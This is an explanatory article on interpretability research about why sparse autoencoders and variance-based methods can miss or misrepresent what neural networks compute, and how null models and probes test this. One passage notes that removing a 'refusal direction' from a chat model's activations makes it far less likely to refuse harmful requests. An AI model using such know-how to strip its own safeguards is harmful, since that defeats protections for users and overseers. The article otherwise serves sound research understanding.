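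We would expect this from the formula. For a feature present half the time, the variance is proportional to the square of the distance between the "present" and "absent" patterns. A tenfold gap in variance therefore means the hard feature's patterns are only about a third as far apart as the easy feature's. If the network is equally confident in both answers, its output weights must be about three times as sensitive along the hard direction. A reconstruction error of a given length would then cause about ten times as much KL divergence in the hard answer as in the easy one.

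### Why the easy feature takes up more of the variance

Learning order explains part of the gap between the two features' shares of the variance. The networks learn the easy feature almost at once. Even in an untrained network, a linear classifier can recover it from the last hidden layer with 98 percent accuracy. Its share of the variance keeps growing long after the network has mastered it, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

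Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of X and Y is true. A network can compute it as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these methods produce different intermediate activations. Predicting the activations from the final answer alone will miss some of this activity. To include it, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the full pattern of bits that the hard feature depends on, instead of from their sum modulo 2. A large gap remained if the network had learned both features together, but the gap disappeared if it had learned the hard feature first. In that case, the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more of the activity than the easy one.

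This is partly reassuring for SAEs. Some of the computation behind the hard answer accounts for a fair amount of variance, so an SAE might find latents for particular bit patterns even if it has none for the answer itself. A researcher would still have to work out how those latents combine.

Factors besides difficulty affected how much variance a feature took up. Of two equally hard features, one present in 10 percent of the data took up less variance than one present in half of it. Transformers that gave several answers in sequence generally represented the earlier ones more strongly, and answers with more possible values tended to take up more variance.

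Networks don't always represent the easy feature more strongly. In one set of experiments, image classifiers with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. With a common optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the MLPs represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. These exceptions make variance an even less reliable guide to a feature's role, because they show that variance depends on unrelated details of training.

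### What methods based on variance overlook

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most and ranks them by variance. In Lampinen and colleagues' MLPs, a plot of the top two components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. Its performance on the hard feature improved only when they kept at least four components. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even lower-ranked components.

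The same thing happens when researchers compare networks by their activations. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues suggested that SAEs would have a similar problem, because their squared-error loss favours features with high variance. They didn't train any SAEs to check, and SAEs are more flexible than principal components. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides some support, since its SAEs mostly missed the rarer features in synthetic data despite reconstructing it fairly well. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why SAEs could miss features, based on overlap rather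 than variance. In its mathematical model, an SAE underestimates features that share directions with others, and the error grows with the overlap until some features vanish.

It's debatable whether "bias" is the right word for this imbalance, because it comes from real differences between the two computations and has real effects. For example, it makes the hard answer easier to disturb. It can also affect later learning. In the 2024 experiments, new classifiers trained on the MLPs' activations relied mainly on the easy feature when both features were highly predictive of the label. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues were sympathetic to this objection to the word, but replied that researchers who use variance as a measure of importance will draw biased conclusions about what a network computes, whatever the imbalance is called.

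Ignoring variance wouldn't solve the problem. The last hidden layer has many dimensions, but the MLP has only two outputs, so J has two rows and at most two independent directions in that layer can affect the answers. Rescaling every direction to have the same variance would mostly magnify noise. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers often choose what to intervene on using variance-based methods, so they could still miss the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues suggest describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, since anyone who knew that the MLP gave two answers would notice that the easy feature explained only one of them.

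### Computing with encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted value that would decrypt to the result of the same step on the unencrypted data.

A simplified version of one such scheme encrypts a bit m as m + 2r + pq, where p is a secret odd number, r is a small random number and q is a large one. The decrypted bit is 1 if dividing the result by p leaves an odd remainder, and 0 if the remainder is even. With p = 101, two possible encryptions of 1 are 712 (r = 2, q = 7) and 512 (r = 3, q = 5). Their sum is 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12 and decrypts to 0, the sum of the bits modulo 2. Their product is 364,544, which leaves a remainder of 35 and decrypts to 1, the product of the bits. The computer can carry out both operations without knowing p or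 either original bit.

Almost all the variation in these encrypted numbers comes from q, which has no effect on the decrypted answer. A dictionary could reconstruct the numbers very accurately and still reveal nothing about the bits. The numbers do encode the bits, and the computation depends on them, but they don't correspond to any direction or large pattern in the data.

The homomorphic encryption example shows only that a system can compute reliably without storing its variables in a form that researchers can easily read. Nobody is claiming that language models encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues think similar limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats. How close real networks come to using simple formats is an empirical question.

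### Whether SAE mistakes affect the output

One way to investigate this in language models is to look at what SAEs fail to reconstruct. If their errors were mostly in directions the model doesn't use, replacing an activation with its reconstruction would do little harm.

In the first test, in March 2024, a researcher replaced activations in GPT2-small's residual stream with SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activation. Although the squared error was the same, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer. The gap remained when the researcher replaced the activation of only one token, so it wasn't only due to errors adding up across tokens. The reconstruction errors seemed to be concentrated in the directions that matter to the model's output. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of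 attention layers, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

However, random points were a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a change in a random direction is quite unlike the usual differences between activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the activation along the difference between two of them. These changes generally caused about as much KL divergence as SAE errors of the same size. The match was very close in layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

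*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found a similar pattern. When the experimenters moved one activation step by step towards another, the model's response changed most sharply at about step 41, whether the target was a real activation or an SAE reconstruction of one. For random targets, the sharpest change came at about step 52.

These results make the example with two directions look extreme. GPT2-small is more sensitive to changes in the directions along which its activations normally vary than to changes in random directions, so variance is some guide to what the model uses. But an SAE error does about as much damage as ordinary variation of the same size. Training on squared error doesn't seem to have concentrated the SAE's errors in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

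### What is in the unexplained part

SAE errors also have structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted them from the original activations in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activation could predict roughly half of the typical error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. This would be impossible if the errors were random noise. The length of the error was even easier to predict. Large SAEs also tended to do poorly on the tokens that small SAEs reconstructed worst.

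The part of the error that a linear function can predict may largely consist of features the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers over a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active latents was held fixed, but it fell slightly in other layers. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target less well than SAEs trained on the linear part, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.

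Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that much of the nonlinear error doesn't consist of missing features. If so, larger dictionaries may never remove it. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

They then tested whether each part affects the output by splicing an SAE into the larger Gemma model and adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to its reconstruction. Each part restored the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. Both parts therefore affect the output, but some directions within each could still be irrelevant, because the test measured each part only as a whole.

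### Mistakes as parts of a circuit

A small overall loss can hide a large effect on a particular task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the latents that two small language models use for subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They rewrote each activation as its SAE reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, which leaves the model's computation unchanged, and allowed the circuit to include both latents and errors. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained, a score they call faithfulness.

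Circuits of about 100 parts in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma 2 2B preserved most of the models' performance, while preserving half took about 1,500 and 50,000 individual neurons, respectively. The comparison somewhat favours SAEs, because a circuit's parts can include SAE errors, and each error is a whole vector that can carry much more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors of the residual stream SAEs, performance fell severely, however many latents they kept. Removing the errors of the MLP and attention SAEs did less harm. Removing only a few latents from a circuit could also eliminate the models' performance on the task, even with every error left in place.

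A later project, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, investigated what the mistakes contribute. It returned to Gemma 2 2B and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. It first found that Marks and colleagues' measure could give extreme scores when the model's own answer was uncertain. After it removed such sentences, the average score of a circuit with about 1,000 parts fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining sentences and failed almost completely on the others.

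They then replaced nearly all of the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages, which cut faithfulness to 0.13. They guessed that these errors contained intermediate steps in computing a single layer-18 latent for plural subjects. Restoring that latent to its original value was not enough to repair the model, but restoring 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of what the errors contribute therefore seems to pass through latents that SAEs in later layers find.

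It is less clear why SAEs in the earlier layers fail to capture this information. The model may build up a feature over several layers, through intermediate steps that no single layer's SAE learns as a feature. The earlier SAEs may also be missing ordinary features. A reader of the project suggested that the missing information might have small values spread over several dimensions, so that learning it would use several latents and barely reduce the squared error. If so, this would be a real example of SAEs losing the narrow direction.

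The same reader raised the more mundane possibility that removing the errors makes the activations so unusual that later layers stop working properly. But when the researchers replaced the errors from one sentence with those from a sentence whose subject differed in number, the model shifted towards the other verb form, so the errors must contain some information about the sentence. Both explanations could still be partly right. The researchers described their results as preliminary and had not yet tested whether the effect came from the linear or the nonlinear part of the errors.

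## What dictionaries find in untrained networks and with random parts

SAE errors show that a dictionary can leave out things a network uses. A dictionary might also score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. To check for this, researchers run the same analysis on the real network and on a null model, a deliberately uninformative comparison such as a network with random weights. If both get about the same score, a high score is weak evidence that the real network has whatever the null model lacks.

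Passing an interpretability test is weak evidence that a latent came from a trained network if latents from random networks pass almost as often. Suppose 80 percent of a trained network's latents pass, and 75 percent of a random network's do. If a latent drawn from an equal mix of the two passes, the odds that it came from the trained network rise by a factor of only 80/75, or about 1.07. If only 5 percent of the random network's latents passed, the factor would be 16.

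A null model tests only the effect of what it leaves out. A network with random weights still processes real text with the usual tokens and architecture, so comparing it with a trained network shows the effect of the network's training. Researchers can separately test the effect of the SAE's own training by fixing part of the SAE at random values and training the rest on a real network's activations.

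### Five versions of the same network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model. An embedding here is the vector the network looks up for a token before its first layer.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Original | Original |
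| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Original |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Values from before training | Values from before training |
| Control | Original | A new random vector each time a token appears |

The two randomised versions replace each trained matrix with weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, which keeps the weights at realistic sizes. In the control, a word such as "the" has a different vector every time it occurs, so the activations carry no consistent information about the text and any sensible test should fail on them.

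The SAEs kept 32 latents active at a time, from a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activations. Heap and colleagues applied automated interpretability scoring to 100 random latents from each SAE. In their version, the language model used a description of the latent to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the latent was active. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

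The trained network and its three random versions scored much closer to one another than to the control. Explained variance followed broadly the same pattern. Loss recovered couldn't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. The results held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary's size from 16 to 128 times the width of the activations, and when they used ten times as much training text on two of the models.

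One of their variations suggests that the interpretability score doesn't depend much on the quality of the SAE either. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they trained SAEs with only four active latents and a dictionary twice as wide as the activations. These SAEs explained clearly less of the variance than the full-sized ones, but their latents scored about as well.

### Single words and broader patterns

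A latent can get a high score by responding to a single token, since "active on the word *papers*" is an easy description to write and apply. To see how common these latents were, Heap and colleagues added up each latent's activation on each token across its strongest examples, then calculated the entropy of that distribution. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

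This measure did separate the networks. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random ones. The averages below come from the ten randomly chosen latents per version that Heap and colleagues print for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so they are only a rough guide.

| Version | Score, layers 0–16 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–16 |
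|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The control's meaningless latents have the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. Only the trained network has latents with both high entropy and a high score, which respond to many different tokens but can still be captured by a short description. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description worked. The average score doesn't show this difference and can even make the trained network look worse. Among the printed examples, the trained network's average falls to 0.75 in layers 20 to 28, perhaps because abstract latents are harder to describe.

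The written descriptions can also make a latent seem more abstract than it is. In one randomised network, a latent's strongest examples all activated on the token "small", and the language model's description was "Adjectives describing size". Another latent's strongest examples were all the word "tasks", and its description was of nouns for responsibilities and jobs in professional settings. Someone who read only the descriptions might conclude that a network with random weights had concepts of size and work.

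Researchers raised the problem of single-token latents soon after the first version of the work appeared. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the original poster compared the result to a well-known study that used a dead salmon to cast doubt on brain-scanning research. Others replied that the scoring was at fault. One commenter was willing to bet heavily that well-trained SAEs find much worse features in random networks than in real ones. Another did not expect a random network to produce, for example, a latent that tracks a token's position in the text.

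Earlier experiments support these replies. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for these latents. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

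Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know what a good player has to keep track of. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The researchers listed properties of the board, such as a knight being on a particular square, and measured how well latents matched them. One measure, coverage, finds the best-matching latent for each property and averages the match scores. The other, board reconstruction, tests how much of the board can be recovered from the latents that reliably indicate a property. Both run from 0 to 1.

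SAEs trained on the real models did well on both coverage and board reconstruction. With random weights, the scores were 0.11 and 0.01 for chess, and 0.27 and 0.08 for Othello. A game record lists only moves, so a network has to work out the position from the whole sequence, which a random network hasn't been trained to do. A null model can therefore score very badly when the test measures something that can't be read easily from the input. By contrast, the interpretability score counts any regularity, and text has many regularities that persist through random layers.

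A random network still computes something. Its output depends on its input, and its later layers respond to the direction for "small" as they do to other directions. A latent for "small" could therefore be a fair description of part of that computation, even though the computation is useless. A trained network also needs information about which word it is processing, so it may still use such a latent even though a random network has one too. But because the latent would have appeared without any training, its presence is no evidence of what the network learned.

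If a latent appears only in the trained network, that is better evidence that later layers use it, but not proof. An SAE decomposes activations, which the earlier layers produce. If those activations represent a chessboard, the earlier layers have learned to compute that representation. Training probably would not have produced it if nothing later depended on it, but it could be a by-product, as in the x² example.

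In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs might provide only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. They were more cautious when they revised it for a 2026 machine-learning conference as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. There they concluded that a high average score doesn't show that the latents reflect learned computation, but said they weren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks.

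### How sparse structure passes through random layers

Heap and colleagues suggested two reasons why the activations of a random network suit an SAE so well. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the layers may create some of it themselves.

Multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure in the input. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z lists the amounts, most of them zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change from D to WD, but the amounts z stay the same, so the output is a sum of the same few features.

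For example, suppose a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and W has rows (1, −2) and (3, 1). An input containing two units of this feature is (1.2, 1.6), which W maps to (−2.0, 5.2), or two units of the new direction (−1.0, 2.6). An SAE trained on the outputs could find that direction and learn a latent that is active on exactly the inputs that contain the feature. The entries of W could be random, so the latent would describe the data without depending on any training of the network.

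Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random MLP. They made synthetic inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features present at a time, and compared them with unstructured Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. As expected, SAEs needed much less latent activity to explain the structured inputs than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through the MLP. The MLP's outputs looked fairly sparse for both kinds of input, which suggests that a random network can add sparse structure of its own.

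GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, gave a similar result. The vectors were somewhat easier to describe sparsely than noise, though the difference was smaller than for the synthetic data. Passing the vectors and the noise through a random MLP made both easier to describe sparsely. It is not known which of the two causes matters more in a full transformer. If random layers add much of the structure, some of what an SAE finds is a side effect of the architecture rather than a property of the text or something the network learned.

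### Features that dictionaries miss

The null models so far apply ordinary SAEs to random networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests of the SAEs themselves, beginning with the synthetic data whose rarer features they mostly missed. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation by summing about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with the same number of latents as features and an L0 of 20. Because no network was involved, the test measured only whether the SAEs could find the features of the activations.

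The researchers tested four dictionary designs. TopK fixes the number of active latents for each input, BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The researchers think TopK did better because its strict limit on each activation allows fewer alternative solutions.

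A dictionary with almost no correct directions can explain two thirds of the variance because a combination of directions can approximate an activation fairly closely without matching the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for any given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so it alone accounts for roughly 12 percent of the activation's squared length. An SAE can choose about 20 directions for each activation, and training can adjust the directions to suit the data as a whole.

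In a second, more realistic version, the most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Minimising squared error favours common features because leaving out a feature adds error in proportion to how often it appears. The researchers also tested a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average best match of 0.64 at an L0 of 20, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

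So an SAE can fail even at the easier of the two goals, finding the features in the data. The earlier constructions tested whether the network used the structure that a dictionary found in the activations, on the assumption that the dictionary described it correctly. Here the data had a definite list of features, and most of the SAEs explained much of the variance without finding it. Still, 100 dimensions is very few for 3,200 features, and real activations have far more room to keep features apart.

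### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and later repeated the tests on another layer and on Llama 3 8B. The handicaps came in three forms:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns when to use them.
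- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They scored each SAE on explained variance and on two tests of how useful its latents are, probing and causal editing. For probing, they chose the latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new ones. Guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for a word like "Paris" with the values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it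 leaves other facts unchanged.

| BatchTopK SAE, L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the handicapped SAEs match the fully trained ones, but no single handicapped SAE did well on every measure. The paper's headline figures use whichever handicap did best on each measure. The close match on reconstruction and editing comes from SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder, and the one on probing comes from SAEs with a fully frozen decoder. The fully frozen SAEs were much worse at reconstruction and editing.

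The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can still partly learn features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is very close to it. The researchers calculated that the chance of a given feature direction falling that close to any of the starting points is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 combines 0.8 units of the starting direction with 0.6 units of any direction at right angles to it. Almost every feature is nearly at right angles to almost every starting point, so each latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature while keeping a large random component.

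Tightening the limit reduces this freedom. If a latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting point, it can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Under this limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. This result supports the researchers' case more strongly than the result under the original limit, because the decoder's directions are now mostly random and the editing score has barely changed.

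Freezing the decoder in any form still lets the encoder learn when each latent should be active. Interpretability scoring and probing depend only on when latents are active, so the soft-frozen SAE's latents were, unsurprisingly, nearly as interpretable as the fully trained SAE's, with average scores of 0.88 and 0.90 respectively. Freezing the encoder is a tougher test of these measures. About 30 percent of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents still scored above 0.7 for interpretability, which is a lot for latents with random weights but far below the fully trained SAE's result.

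Chance explains the probing result, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will happen to line up with a concept such as sentiment. Fully trained SAEs had a clearer advantage when the probe could use five latents, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.80 for the best of the handicapped ones.

An edit that changes nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because it fails completely on the first part of the score and succeeds on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore little better than no edit. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a handicapped SAE could match them with almost no successful editing. One frozen JumpReLU SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485. The meaningful comparison is in Gemma's layer 12, where the fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs both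 scored well above 0.5.

The researchers also ran significance tests across the three settings, with three random seeds for each SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With so few seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the SAEs are equally good.

The researchers suggest that SAEs may learn mostly without moving their directions far. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of the decoder's directions were still close to where they had started. If this is right, an SAE gets much of its reconstruction score by learning to pick well from a large set of random directions, as in the synthetic data. The researchers don't claim to have confirmed this. They present their results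 as a criticism of the tests and recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design report how far it beats the frozen versions on each measure.

### Same network, different dictionary

Researchers can also test a dictionary by retraining the SAE on the same network with different text, a different random starting point or more latents. If the SAE were recovering one fixed list of features from the network, its latents should stay roughly the same.

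The text an SAE is trained on can determine whether it finds a feature that the network definitely uses. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared SAEs trained on conversations and on general text, using the refusal direction as a case study. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction from a chat model's activations makes the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The SAE trained on general text couldn't rebuild the direction from a few interpretable latents, while the one trained on conversations did considerably better. General text contains few requests for a chat model to refuse, so representing refusal well does little to lower the training loss of a dictionary trained on it.

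Even with the same text, the starting point makes a large difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between seeds. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both of them work, put the figure at about 53 percent for another pair of SAEs, and reported that many of the unshared latents were interpretable. A clear meaning is therefore no guarantee that another SAE would find the same latent. (Some dictionaries trained on a network's output have this problem too.)

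Larger dictionaries agreed less. This fits with Leask and colleagues' finding that the latents of larger SAEs are often combinations of simpler ones, because features can be combined in many ways and little makes two SAEs learn the same combinations. It also makes Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a large enough dictionary will converge on the network's true features less plausible.

The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one to maximise total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7.

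| Activations used (Gemma 2 2B) | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction improved much less over the same range because it was already close to its final level at the start. One ReLU SAE recovered 99.3 percent of the loss after 5 million activations and 99.5 percent after 500 million. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off could end up with a very different dictionary from the one further training would have produced.

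Having the same partner is a much weaker result than being shared. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the small SAE responded to medical topics, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started with the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement may come from those initial weights.

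Interpretability scores didn't track any of this. They sometimes fell as the amount of data grew, and they also depended on which activations the SAE was trained on. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as far apart as possible, instead of at random, the scores were higher in 79 percent of comparisons. Reconstruction got worse, because the chosen activations were unusually long vectors and no longer represented ordinary text.

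More data won't necessarily make dictionaries agree. Ghosh and colleagues proved that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually match one trained on all of it, but only under several conditions, including that training finds the best dictionary and that there is only one. If two very different dictionaries have the same loss, even unlimited activations give no reason to prefer either.

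Measures of agreement between dictionaries also need null models. Any large dictionary contains some direction fairly close to any given direction, so even two random dictionaries will have a similarity well above zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every agreement score with the score random dictionaries would get. With little training compute, the similarity between decoders from different seeds was within 1.5 percent of the random score.

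Disagreement between seeds may be less serious than these percentages suggest. Ghosh and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents also lie in small groups of dimensions that stay the same across seeds. Two SAEs may therefore find the same plane, for example, but different directions within it. A researcher could rely on the plane to learn which part of the activation space carries some information, but couldn't rely on a single labelled latent as a part of the network's mechanism, since another seed would have produced a different one.

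Agreement between SAEs wouldn't prove that the network uses a feature either. Two SAEs could divide the curve y = sin x into the same segments, even though the network that adds x and y doesn't use those segments.

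## Testing whether a network uses a feature

Activations can contain information that a network doesn't use, which was a problem for researchers before SAEs existed. In the late 2010s, many researchers studied language models with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to work out the property. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers usually have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

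### What a successful probe shows

Some of a probe's success may come from its own training rather than from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.8 percent on the random tags and 97.3 percent on real parts of speech, so it could have memorised which word had which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags but only 71.2 percent on the random ones, so its success on the real tags is better evidence about the activations.

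A probe may recover information that the network has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help them with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the activations of one such network with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a similar network trained on ordinary sentences and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63 percent but was still nearly the same for both networks.

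Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from a network to test more directly whether the network used it. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They did this to the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

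| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed, of 768 | Words correct after removal | Words correct with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's last step evidently uses information about parts of speech, because removing it did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. It doesn't seem to use information about where phrases start, although a probe could find this easily. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them took out 738 of the space's 768 dimensions, leaving only 30.

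The result for phrases has limits too. BERT may have used the phrase information in earlier layers. The input in this test also included the words BERT was predicting, which are usually hidden in training. When Elazar and colleagues hid these words, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts hidden words.

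### Decodable and causally effective

Philosophers of cognitive science draw a similar distinction. In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) separates neural activity that varies with something in the world from states that have a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Lampinen and colleagues credit Cao with the practical criterion they adopt, which counts a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode its content and if intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

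In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) developed a similar account for language models. On this account, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to do its task, and the system can misrepresent the property, for example by representing a singular subject as plural and then choosing the wrong verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to the first two but argues that the third isn't needed to decide whether something is a representation.

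The fusiform face area, a brain region that carries information about faces, is a well-known case from neuroscience that meets both of Cao's conditions. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that carrying this information doesn't by itself show that the brain uses the region to recognise faces. The better evidence is that electrically stimulating the region makes people see face-like images, and that damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. Researchers can do the equivalent of both stimulation and damage to a neural network, and much more precisely.

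### Five ways to intervene

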